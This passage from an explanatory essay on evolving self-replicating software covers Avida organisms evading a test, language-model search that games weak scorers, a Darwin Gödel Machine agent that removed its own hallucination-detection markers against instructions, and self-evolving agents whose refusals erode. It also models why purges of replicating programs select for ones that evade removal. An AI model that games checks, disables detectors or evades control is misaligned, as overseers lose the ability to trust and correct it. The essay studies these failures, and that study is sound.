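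He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform their tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards.

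The experimenter finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this happened during the run, organisms had no separate test environment to respond to.

An Avida organism is a short program that can't plan and has no representation of a test or an experimenter, so the organisms did not deceive Ofria in the way the anecdote's title, "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test", suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand different mutants can each perform a new task that speeds up their copying. In 999 of them the task works on any input. The last has a defect that arose independently of the test and makes it stall on a few particular numbers, which happen to be those the test uses. Without the test, this mutant would be a slightly faulty one among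 many fast ones. The test deletes the other 999 and leaves it as the only fast copier in the population, so its descendants take over, as any faster copier's would.

Invented numbers can also illustrate the second adaptation. Suppose that performing a task makes an organism copy itself four times as fast, that every offspring carries a mutation and is therefore tested, and that the test deletes any offspring that performs the task there. In a given time, an organism that never performs the task leaves one copy, which survives. An organism that always performs it leaves four, and the test deletes them all. One that performs it half the time leaves 2.5 copies on average, and half of those survive. That gives it 1.25 surviving copies, a quarter more than the organism that never performs the task. If the task only doubled the speed, it would leave 0.75 surviving copies and fall behind. Whether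 the second adaptation is an advantage therefore depends on how large the reward is and how often the test is applied, and an experimenter who knew both could roughly predict the result.

The published account is short and omits how many populations did this and how long it took. One case can't show that populations in general resist the removal of a useful trait, but it does show that a test can select for organisms that behave differently when tested, provided the trait is useful outside the test and something in the test's inputs differs from ordinary life or varies by chance.

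### How common such outcomes are

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, and researchers whose fitness functions worked the first time had nothing to submit. The 32 cases therefore show that these outcomes happen, but not in what share of experiments. The collection may also leave out many failures, since many researchers fix such a fault and forget about it. The paper proposes a survey of how often practitioners are surprised. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) claims that nearly all of them have seen a sensible fitness function produce undesirable behaviour, but it bases this on experience, not a count. Even if the claim is right, such behaviour could be rare, because the claim includes researchers who have seen it only once in twenty years of experiments.

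The figures for program repair are better because researchers can check by hand whether a patch that passes the tests fixes the fault. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that Qi and colleagues did this for GenProg and two similar systems and found that the "overwhelming majority" of such patches were wrong. Most of them amounted to deleting part of the program. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019) adds that a system that could only delete code produced at least as many correct patches as the evolutionary ones. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) reports that when researchers wrote extra tests to expose the errors and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. Patches in this field usually passed the tests without fixing the program,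 but the tests were weak and the correct repairs were hard to reach, so the figure should not be applied to problems where neither is true.

The nearest thing to a count for current systems comes from IBM Research. In these systems a language model rewrites the programs, as in Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments, and an automatic scorer decides which ones to keep. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-examined 600 logged runs, forty for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. They were mainly interested in cost, but they also re-ran leading programs to see whether they did the task. Three of the five scorers had accepted programs that skipped most of it. The other two, for mathematical constructions, checked the output properly and served as controls.

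On one task a program had to schedule 300 transactions, and the best one scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run on that task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. But under one of the three search methods, all forty winning programs there scheduled every transaction. When the researchers counted only programs that did the whole task, the fivefold advantage over sampling programs independently shrank to 2 per cent. The frequency of exploits evidently depends on how carefully somebody wrote the scorer and on how the search works, and there may be no general rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling rates from different tasks and set-ups.

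An exploit that is rare among new programs can still take over a run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program with an inflated score is selected more often as a parent, so its exploit spreads through the population. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used such searches to speed up computer systems, exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one exploit, a program meant to balance the load among the specialised parts of a large model, called experts, gave 97 per cent of them no weight.

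Language models can also write exploits that random mutation would be unlikely to produce. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms, reports that the system defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve's developers had added an agent that checks a user's set-up for known loopholes before a run. It caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared during runs.

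### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the program that does the editing, whereas in the systems above a language model edits programs that solve some outside problem. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The model stays fixed while the code evolves. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its attempts at a benchmark, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

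After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements carried over to other language models, which suggests they were real. An agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks when run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour. A benchmark chosen by people determines which agents reproduce, so this is the breeder scenario, though researchers dispute how close the system comes to the other scenario.

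The unintended behaviour appeared in a side experiment. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote a false record of having used a tool, such as a report that all its tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers set the system to evolve agents that did this less. To detect it, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent got up to 1 point for showing no imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

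In 150 rounds the system produced one agent that scored 1.67 by honest means, and some changes in its lineage tried to strip false tool records out of the text. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, by removing the code that added the markers despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but without the markers the detector could no longer catch them.

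This closely resembles the program that deleted GenProg's target files. In both cases, the score depended on something the evolving code could alter. The researchers had already hidden the detection functions from the agents, because agents that could see them cheated more often. Hiding the functions did not eliminate the cheating, since the markers still had to be in code the agents could edit. This example comes from one agent in one run, scored on three tasks. The researchers caught it because they kept every version of the code.

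### Agents that learn from their own work

A larger body of research concerns "self-evolving agents", which change their own memory, tools, instructions or model weights as they work. Most of these systems meet the conditions for evolution loosely at best, because they consist of one agent that accumulates changes, with no population of competing copies. Something like selection still acts on the changes, since the agent keeps those that helped it complete tasks. Safety is usually not a criterion for keeping a change, and several studies have measured how the agents' safety changes over time.

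In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In the memory experiment, an agent built on a large Qwen coding model worked through three rounds of ordinary software faults and stored the strategies it drew from them. With these strategies in memory, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search rearranged the steps an agent used to solve programming problems. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts and combined them, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful when the request is harmful.

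Another of their experiments looks more like Krcah's towers. A customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on offered refunds freely. Over 100 simulated rounds, its behaviour was stable until it deteriorated sharply at round 60, soon after that refund. Across 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models given such memories acted against the interests of the user or the business more than 60 per cent of the time, and never did so without them. However, the researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the figure measures how readily models follow a bad precedent, not how often they would acquire one. Agents in the study also created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, but there is no earlier, safer level to compare this with.

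An agent can become less safe even when it learns only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a memory filled only from such tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing household chores in a simulation. They then tested the agents on harmful requests from three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. On a benchmark of harmful web tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, the increases were smaller, between about 2 and 7 percentage points.

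A longer prompt can by itself make a model behave worse, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rates stayed close to where they had started. For GPT-4o on the web tasks, the rate was 38 per cent with the extra instructions and 51 per cent with memories gathered as it worked. The content of the memories was therefore responsible for the worse behaviour. The memories record completed tasks and include no examples of tasks that the agent should have declined.

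The most careful comparison, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), pairs each agent that changes itself with a twin that does not. It uses 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The early tasks reward habits such as completeness or speed, and the later ones test whether those habits cause harm elsewhere, for example when the assistant sends private details to an employer. The agents that changed themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the twins, but they failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins failed in none.

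That contrast overstates the effect. The researchers used an automated search that rewrote tasks until the changing agent failed and its twin did not, so the zero is largely a product of the search, and they acknowledge that the cases may not be representative. Across every version of a task that the search tried, the changing agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32 per cent) and their twins in 833 (about 24 per cent). Only the changing agent failed in 514 attempts, and only its twin failed in 242. That difference is too large to be chance, but the changes sometimes made an agent safer. Even these figures come from tasks that the search had steered towards failure, so neither rate can be used to predict how an assistant would behave in ordinary use.

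Researchers have found partial remedies. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues let agents store records of refusing harmful requests alongside records of completed tasks. This made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

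## Why is a population of evolving replicators hard to steer?

Charles Ofria stopped his Avida organisms from copying faster, but only because he could follow every line of descent and delete organisms during a run. People who want to control self-copying programs can usually do no more than find some of the copies, delete them and count what is left. The argument that this often fails or makes matters worse is partly evolutionary and partly ecological.

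The evolutionary part has four premises:

1. The programs copy themselves, and the copies inherit their parent's traits with occasional changes.
2. Some of the possible changes make a program harder to remove.
3. The population makes enough copies for such a change to turn up, or it has turned up already.
4. The operator's removal leaves enough of the changed programs alive for their number to grow.

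If all four are true, each round of removal makes the hard-to-remove programs a larger share of the population, and they eventually replace the ones the operator set out to delete.

The ecological part needs two more:

5. The populations on the system affect one another's numbers.
6. The operator's action removes or starves something that was holding down a population he doesn't want.

In that case a purge can increase the number of unwanted programs even if nothing mutates.

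### How much removal is enough

Suppose that every program becomes R programs in each cycle, and that the operator then deletes a share c_i of the programs of variant i. Each program of that variant leaves R(1 − c_i) survivors on average. The variant dwindles if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. To eradicate the whole population, the operator needs

R(1 − c_i) < 1 for every variant i.

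To shrink a variant that multiplies R-fold each cycle, an operator must delete more than 1 − 1/R of its copies each time. The threshold is half for programs that double, 90 per cent for those that multiply tenfold, and 99 per cent for those that multiply a hundredfold.

If programs multiply tenfold each cycle (R = 10) and the operator deletes 99 per cent of them, a population of one million ordinary programs shrinks to a tenth of its size each cycle. Suppose one program among them is resistant, perhaps because a copying error changed the byte sequence that the operator's scanner looks for. If the scanner catches only half of that program's descendants, their number grows fivefold per cycle.

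| Cycle | Ordinary programs | Resistant programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 100,005 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 725 |
| 6 | 1 | 15,625 | 15,626 |
| 8 | under 1 | 390,625 | 390,625 |
| 9 | under 1 | 1,953,125 | 1,953,125 |

After four cycles the total has fallen by more than 99.9 per cent, but 625 of the remaining 725 programs are resistant. An operator who watched only the total would wrongly think the job was nearly done. By the ninth cycle the population is almost twice its original size, and deleting all the ordinary programs would no longer make any difference.

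These figures are averages, and a single program can be unlucky, though that is rare here. The first resistant program makes ten copies, each with a 50% chance of surviving a purge, so the operator deletes all ten about once in a thousand purges.

A variant can also survive the scanner by copying faster. If the scanner catches 99 per cent of a program's copies but the program makes 150 per cycle, an average of 1.5 survive and its lineage grows. Even an operator who deletes programs at random therefore favours those that copy faster.

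Without the purge, the resistant program would probably not have spread in a full memory. If the memory holds a million programs and the system chooses which to delete regardless of kind, each program leaves one descendant on average, and a lone variant's line usually dies out by chance. By deleting the ordinary programs, the operator frees the space that the resistant program's descendants need.

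### Whether a resistant program turns up

Without the resistant program, the purge would have worked unless a new one arose along the way. The million ordinary programs make ten million copies in the first cycle, their survivors make one million in the second, and so on. For a starting population N₀, the number of copies made before the line dies out is

n = N₀R / (1 − R(1 − c)),

which here comes to about 11.1 million. If each copy has a chance μ of being a resistant mutant, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − e^(−μn).

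If μ is one in a billion, this probability is about 1 per cent. At one in ten million it is 67 per cent, and at one in a million a resistant program is practically certain to arise. The scanner will delete about half of these mutants in the cycle they arise in, which lowers the chance that one of them founds a lasting line. When μ is one in ten million, that chance is 43 per cent instead of 67.

Only the product of μ and n matters, so an operator who can't change the mutation rate can get the same benefit by acting early. If he starts when there are a thousand programs, they make about 11,000 copies before they die out, and even a mutation rate of one in a million yields a resistant program in only about 1 per cent of purges. If he instead deletes barely enough, 91 per cent of the million each cycle, the population still shrinks, but so slowly that it makes 100 million copies before dying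 out, nine times as many as at the earlier deletion rate. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* likewise identifies the starting size and the speed of decline as decisive for whether a threatened population adapts in time.

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts in time to avoid extinction. Conservationists hope for it, and doctors treating infections try to prevent it. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) gives the expected number of new resistant mutants as the starting population size times the mutation rate, divided by the rate of decline. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, with a mutation rate of one in a million, produces one resistant mutant on average before it dies out.

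Most such mutants' lines die out. If the resistant type grows by only 1 per cent per generation, a lone mutant's line has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving, because a few early deaths can end it. Escape looked easier in the worked example because the resistant program had a very large advantage. But a population that will recover can first look as if it is dying out. If one resistant individual is present at the start and its line survives, the average population falls for about 265 generations, to around 1,400, before it begins to recover.

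Resistant variants may also exist before anybody tries to remove them. Orr and Unckless calculate that these variants are more likely than new mutations to rescue the population when their initial share exceeds the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. In this example, that threshold is one individual among the 10,000. A faster purge gives new mutants fewer chances to arise, but it doesn't eliminate resistant variants that already exist. *Evolutionary rescue*, a review of work in medicine and conservation, reports that researchers in the two fields independently concluded that existing variants usually contribute most, but that they had analysed a limited set of scenarios and done little to test the conclusion.

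Escape is much less likely if it takes two independent changes. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* models viruses that must alter two separate sites to get past a host's defences, and it multiplies the two mutation rates. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of both is one in a trillion. If the programs make 11.1 million copies during a purge, about one purge in 90,000 would then produce an escaping program, provided that having only one of the changes gives a program no advantage.

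### Resistance in bacteria, pests and programs

Researchers who want bacteria to evolve resistance give them an antibiotic dose that some survive. *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance* describes a robotic system that can run 864 populations at once for weeks. Every 4.2 hours, it adjusts each population's antibiotic dose to keep growth at half the rate of the original bacteria without the drug. The required dose rises as the bacteria become more resistant, so it measures their resistance over time.

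The second premise, that some available change makes removal harder, has repeatedly held for insects. Orr and Unckless note that insecticide resistance often comes from rapid change at a single gene. *Dynamics of cancer recurrence* (2013) describes the same decline and regrowth in tumours, where a clone of resistant cells can establish itself while the rest of the tumour shrinks.

Engineered bacteria are a closer parallel to software, because people design the containment and build it into the organism. A kill switch is a genetic circuit meant to kill the bacterium if it leaves its intended surroundings, and any mutation that disables the circuit lets it escape. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes that if a single gene controls the switch, escape mutants will almost certainly appear in populations large enough to treat a field. In experiments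 it cites, even optimised switches let far more bacteria escape than field use would allow.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry extend the claim to AI. They write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because containment selects most strongly for ways of getting around it. They compare AI systems to bacteria under antibiotics and make an exception only for control that is 100 per cent effective.

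The comparison supports the direction of the claim, but not the word "strongest". If control removes a fraction c of the programs it can reach, a variant that escapes removal leaves 1/(1 − c) times as many survivors as one that does not. At 99 per cent removal, that is a hundredfold advantage, which hardly any other trait could match. At 10 per cent, the advantage is only 11 per cent, and a program that copied twice as fast would do much better. Selection for escape is therefore weak when control is light, and greatest when removal is severe but still leaves survivors.

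In the theoretical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), harsher penalties for copying can favour AI systems that feign compliance or escape.

There is less evidence from digital organisms than from biological ones. The closest digital case is Ofria's test, which selected for organisms that escaped deletion, but it is a single anecdote. In Tierra, some parasites overcame the resistance of their hosts, though nobody was trying to remove anything.

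Boudry accepts the core of the claim. If AI systems began to reproduce without supervision, he expects it would be very hard to stamp them out completely, since every attempt would favour the systems that best evaded it. He expects an arms race that neither side would win permanently, because defenders would adapt too.

The worked example leaves that out, because the operator goes on using the same scanner for nine cycles. Suppose instead that he notices the 625 resistant programs after the fourth cycle and finds a way to delete 95 per cent of them each cycle. Their number then halves every cycle, and they make only 12,500 more copies before they die out. If escaping the new method also takes one mutation, with a chance of one in ten million per copy, the chance that any program escapes is about 0.1 per cent. If he waits until the ninth cycle, the resistant programs make 39 million more copies,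 and the chance is 98 per cent. Whether the arms race stays manageable thus depends largely on how soon the operator notices the survivors, and he has no reason to look for them while the total number of programs is falling.

### When a purge helps the programs it was meant to reduce

The ecological part of the argument goes back to the 1920s, when the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona was studying fish catches landed at Trieste, Fiume and Venice between 1905 and 1923. Sharks and other predatory fish made up a larger share of the catch from 1915 to 1920, when the First World War had reduced fishing. D'Ancona suspected that fishing normally helps the fish that predators eat, and he asked his father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, for a proof. *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (Ginoux, 2018) describes this history and sets out the equations that Volterra published in 1926.

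Let x be the number of harmful programs on a system and y the number of programs that hunt them. The hunters reproduce only by exploiting the harmful programs, much as Tierra's hyper-parasites used the processors of parasites. Then

dx/dt = x(a − by)

dy/dt = y(−c + d·x)

Here a is the rate at which the harmful programs multiply when left alone, and b is how much each hunter lowers that rate. The hunters die off at rate c when they have nothing to hunt, and each harmful program raises their growth rate by d. (This c is not the share removed in the earlier formula.) Both populations stop changing when both brackets equal zero, at x = c/d and y = a/b.

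With a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.5 and d = 0.001, the balance is 500 harmful programs and 100 hunters. If an operator starts deleting both kinds at a rate of 0.3, the harmful programs' growth rate drops from 1 to 0.7, and the hunters' death rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The new balance is 0.8/0.001 = 800 harmful programs, 60 per cent more than before the deletions, and 0.7/0.01 = 70 hunters.

Each population's level depends on what the other one needs. The hunters can hold steady only if there are enough harmful programs for births to match deaths, and once the operator adds to their deaths, they need 800 instead of 500. The harmful programs grow more slowly than before, so 70 hunters are enough to keep them in check. What the operator deletes therefore matters a good deal:

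| What the operator deletes at rate 0.3 | Harmful programs | Hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 100 |
| Both kinds | 800 | 70 |
| Harmful programs only | 500 | 70 |
| Hunters only | 800 | 100 |

Deleting only the harmful programs leaves their number unchanged. The operator deletes some of the programs that the hunters would have deleted, so 30 hunters starve and the rest delete correspondingly fewer. A general purge increases the number of harmful programs only because it also deletes hunters.

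In this model, an operator who gradually strengthens the general purge will see the number of harmful programs grow until shortly before they die out. At a purge rate of 0.9, the populations balance at 1,400 harmful programs and 10 hunters. Above a rate of 1, the harmful programs can't multiply fast enough to replace their losses, even with no hunters left, and both kinds die out. This is the earlier eradication condition in continuous time.

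The two populations in Volterra's model usually cycle around the balance point without settling on it, and his law describes their averages over these cycles. A single purge changes the size of the swings but not the averages. If the operator starts with 500 harmful programs and 100 hunters and halves both populations once, 250 harmful programs and 50 hunters remain. The harmful programs recover first and peak at about 1,250 before the hunters catch up. If he halves only the harmful programs, the hunters run short of prey, and the harmful programs still rise past 500, to about 880.

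Farmers have met the same problem. If a pest has a natural predator, spraying reduces both at first, but the pest may then return in much greater numbers than before, well above the level that causes economic damage. *Major open problems in chaos theory and nonlinear dynamics* (2013) calls this the paradox of pesticides and cites experiments in which it occurred. In the survey's simulations, the pest resurges even when the spray kills only the pest.

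Timing can reverse the result. The same survey finds that spraying while both populations are large can reduce both of them. In the software example, an operator who halves the populations when they stand at 1,000 and 200 brings them to their balance point of 500 and 100, and the swings stop. If they are already at that point, halving them starts the swings. An operator who doesn't know how many hunters there are, or that there are any, can't tell whether a purge will stop the swings or start them.

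### How far to trust the equations

D'Ancona's fish data are weaker evidence than they are usually taken to be. His figures were shares of the catch, not counts of fish in the sea, and the war may have changed which fish the boats brought in as well as how much. Volterra's equations also leave out nearly everything about real populations. Ginoux defends Volterra against critics on this point because Volterra knew the limits of his model and went on to consider crowding, seasons, migration and larger numbers of species.

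Crowding matters most for software, because memory is finite. Suppose the harmful programs would stop multiplying at 2,000 even without hunters. Before the purge, the balance is 500 harmful programs and 75 hunters. Deleting both kinds at a rate of 0.3 still raises the number of harmful programs to 800. That number peaks at 1,000 when the rate reaches 0.5, because the last hunters disappear there. A stronger purge reduces the harmful programs, but they don't fall below 500 until the rate passes 0.75. A purge can therefore still increase the harmful programs when memory is crowded, but over a narrower range of deletion rates.

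Predators also get full, or run out of time to hunt. The entomologist C. S. Holling studied this limit by having a blindfolded assistant tap around a table for sandpaper discs. The more discs there were, the more she found in a minute, but each increase added less than the one before. Predators with this limit need enough prey to replace their dead, so killing some predators still raises the number of prey at which the two populations balance, although the swings around that balance behave differently.

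Other additions can strengthen the effect. *Predator-prey models* (Diz-Pita, 2025) reviews versions of the equations in which prey avoid predators. In birds and other vertebrates, this avoidance reduces prey numbers even when the predators kill none, so counting kills underestimates the effect of removing the predators. *A model of predation and survival* (2025) describes cases with three species in which a higher death rate makes a population grow faster.

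The argument depends on the hunters living off the harmful programs. A virus scanner doesn't multiply by catching viruses, and its owner keeps it running even when they become rare. Volterra's principle therefore gives no reason to expect deleting viruses to weaken a scanner. It applies to systems where programs depend on one another to reproduce, as they did in Tierra. Ray's Tierra runs with and without a parasite also suggest that removing one population can change others, though he wasn't testing a purge.

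Competition can produce a similar surprise without any hunters. If two kinds of program fill a shared memory and the operator deletes one, the other can expand into the freed space, so deleting the most common nuisance may only make room for another.

### Where the argument breaks down

Evolution requires variation, so a population of identical programs that copy themselves exactly cannot evolve. Under 99 per cent removal, a million ordinary programs fall to an average of one after six cycles and then disappear. Ordinary software copies itself almost without error, so most self-copying programs don't vary unless somebody has written variation into them or keeps releasing new versions. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems that have copied themselves so far did not evolve to do so, but they think such copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

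Exact copying does not help, however, if a resistant kind already exists. The resistant program in the table was present from the beginning and needed no further mutation to take over. Switching off deliberate copying errors also does not always stop genomes from changing. After Ray did this in Tierra, parasites kept rearranging genomes.

The argument also fails when the population is too small to produce a resistant variant before it dies out, or when removal is complete. For example, a researcher whose programs all run on one computer can switch it off. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

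Eradication is possible without complete control. Under the condition derived above, an operator facing programs that multiply tenfold each cycle can miss 5 per cent of every variant in every cycle and still eliminate them all. Smallpox died out although vaccinators never reached everyone, because the vaccine worked against every strain in circulation and left the virus too few people to infect. The difficulty is that the operator must remove enough of every variant, including those nobody has seen yet. Unless the operator knows that no program can evade the removal method by more than a little, there is no way to work out how much removal would be enough, and complete control is the only safe rule.

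None of this requires the programs to want anything. The resistant program in the table differs from the others in a few bytes that a scanner happened to check for, but it may otherwise behave identically. If the originals sorted files, so do the two million that escaped. The only problem they cause could be that they fill the memory.

Harm can still increase as a side effect of control, depending on how the control works. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* considers a drug or vaccine that slows a virus's growth inside its host without stopping it. Slower growth reduces both harm to the host and spread to other hosts. A strain that grows faster makes up for the lost spread, and it may be more dangerous than the original to untreated hosts. Similarly, an operator who slows down every program on a shared machine would help the programs that take processor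 time most aggressively to displace the others.

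## Has self-replicating software outside the laboratory evolved?

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves across real machines since the early 1980s, so they are the obvious place to look for evolution outside a simulator. Programmers made nearly all the changes in them. A few changes happened by accident and passed to later copies, which is how evolution starts, but no documented case goes beyond one such change.

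### Where the differences between viruses come from

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a piece of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm is a complete program that travels between machines by itself. Both reproduce, and both are subject to selection, since a copy that antivirus software misses goes on to make more copies. But new inherited differences rarely arise, because computers copy files almost perfectly.

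Most of the differences that do exist come from programmers. Some early PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, a few of them only two or three instructions apart, and Spafford attributed these to people who had altered the code to get past antivirus software or do different damage. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) uses biology more loosely, comparing 25 years of malware to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another on the same ground. That comparison would hold even if people wrote every "species" of malware. Spafford expected existing viruses to keep spreading for years even if nobody wrote another one, but without programmers, selection would have had very little new variation to act on.

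Other viruses change because their authors programmed them to. A polymorphic virus writes each copy in a different form, for instance by scrambling it with a new random key, so a scanner that looks for a fixed sequence of bytes misses it. The copies still do the same things. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, call this cryptic variation, as opposed to functional variation, which alters what a program does. They point out that once defenders can recognise what such a virus does, every copy is equally easy to detect, whatever its form. A copy that slips past a scanner because of its particular form also can't pass that advantage on, because scrambling with a new key gives its own copies different forms.

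A virus evolves without a programmer when it passes on unplanned changes that help it spread. Spafford thought that no virus had done this. He checked viruses against nine properties that other researchers had proposed as marks of life, and evolution was one of those they lacked. Some viruses acted like predators (Den Zuk overwrote copies of another virus, Brain), but programmers had written that behaviour.

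Spafford argued that a virus able to evolve would have to be far larger than most programs and probably larger than the operating system. His argument depends on the virus having to carry its own machinery for evolving. Ray's 80-instruction ancestor in Tierra didn't have to, because the simulator supplied that machinery. Ray nevertheless agreed about viruses and worms, describing them as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution".

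### Accidental variants and hybrids

Iliopoulos and colleagues describe two cases that come closer to evolution. In the first, random corruption changed a non-essential part of a virus called CIH but left its copying code intact. Most scanners failed to detect the altered virus. In the second, a fault in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are written in the programming language built into documents, and produced thousands of variants. Many of these still worked because the viruses had been written to continue after an error, and a variant could reproduce as long as its one copying command survived.

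These changes amount to one step of evolution, because nobody planned them, the variants passed them on, and escaping a scanner is a clear advantage. But Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far the altered CIH virus spread compared with the original, or whether any variant acquired a second useful change.

Viruses and worms can also combine. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that together formed infections unlike either parent, though most of these could not reproduce. Botezatu (2012) explains in *Virus infects worm by mistake* that viruses infect program files and a worm is a program file, so a virus may infect a worm on the same computer. When the worm copies itself to another machine, it carries the virus along. The antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million infected files, or 0.4 per cent, and believed they had arisen by accident.

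The company's press release, Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012), claimed that the hybrids "can spread more rapidly". It also put the number of hybrids worldwide at 260,000, by applying the 0.4 per cent to an estimated 65 million malware samples. Neither figure measures spread. The 40,000 are infected files, which could include many copies of a few successful hybrids or many hybrids that formed separately by accident and never spread. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012), a news report, noted that the company had no evidence that a hybrid did more damage than its two parents would separately on the same computer. It added that the virus might break the worm.

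A virus that cannot travel between computers by itself gets further by infecting a worm, but none of these accounts measures whether the hybrid spreads better than the worm alone. It might spread less well, because a scanner can recognise either the worm's code or the virus's. If scanners missed 40 per cent of the worm's copies and, independently, 40 per cent of the virus's, they would miss only 16 per cent of the hybrids. If the virus's code happened to hide the worm's, scanners could detect only the virus and would miss 40 per cent of the hybrids, the same share as for the worm alone.

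Antivirus software may even create variants. Botezatu describes a hypothetical case in which a scanner removes a virus from an infected worm and leaves behind a working worm that differs slightly from the original. A scanner that looks for the original's exact form may then miss the cleaned one. Iliopoulos and colleagues also report that disinfected worms can go unnoticed. Here the removal itself would introduce the error, whereas the operator in the worked example of the purge only selected among variants that copying errors had produced.

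### Why most random changes break a program

Such accidents are rare because copying is accurate and because ordinary machine code is brittle. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, x86, the instruction set of most personal computers at the time, tolerates only a fraction of 1 per cent of random changes. They put the ideal share of neutral mutations, which leave a program working as well as before, at 10 to 40 per cent. With that many, a population can accumulate harmless changes until it comes across a useful one.

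Measurements on ordinary software seem to contradict them. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to 22 programs, including a web server, a compression tool and several sorting routines. They edited only the code that each program's tests exercised. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped a statement in the source code or an instruction in the assembly code, a readable form of machine code. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

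Weak tests would inflate these numbers, since a broken program can pass a test that doesn't check for the fault, but they explain only part of the result. The sorting routines had tests that covered all their code, and 26.7 per cent of their variants still passed, compared with 43.7 per cent for the larger and less thoroughly tested programs. The researchers also read 35 surviving variants of one sorting routine and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output.

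The two sets of figures describe different kinds of damage. A random change to machine code can produce a meaningless instruction or spoil an address. Schulte and colleagues only rearranged statements or instructions that were already valid. Jumps in assembly code also refer to named places, much as jumps in Tierra refer to templates, so an extra instruction doesn't misdirect them. A virus corrupted on a disk has no such protection, so the low figure is probably the better guide to accidents in the wild. The high figure shows that the brittleness depends on the form in which the code changes.

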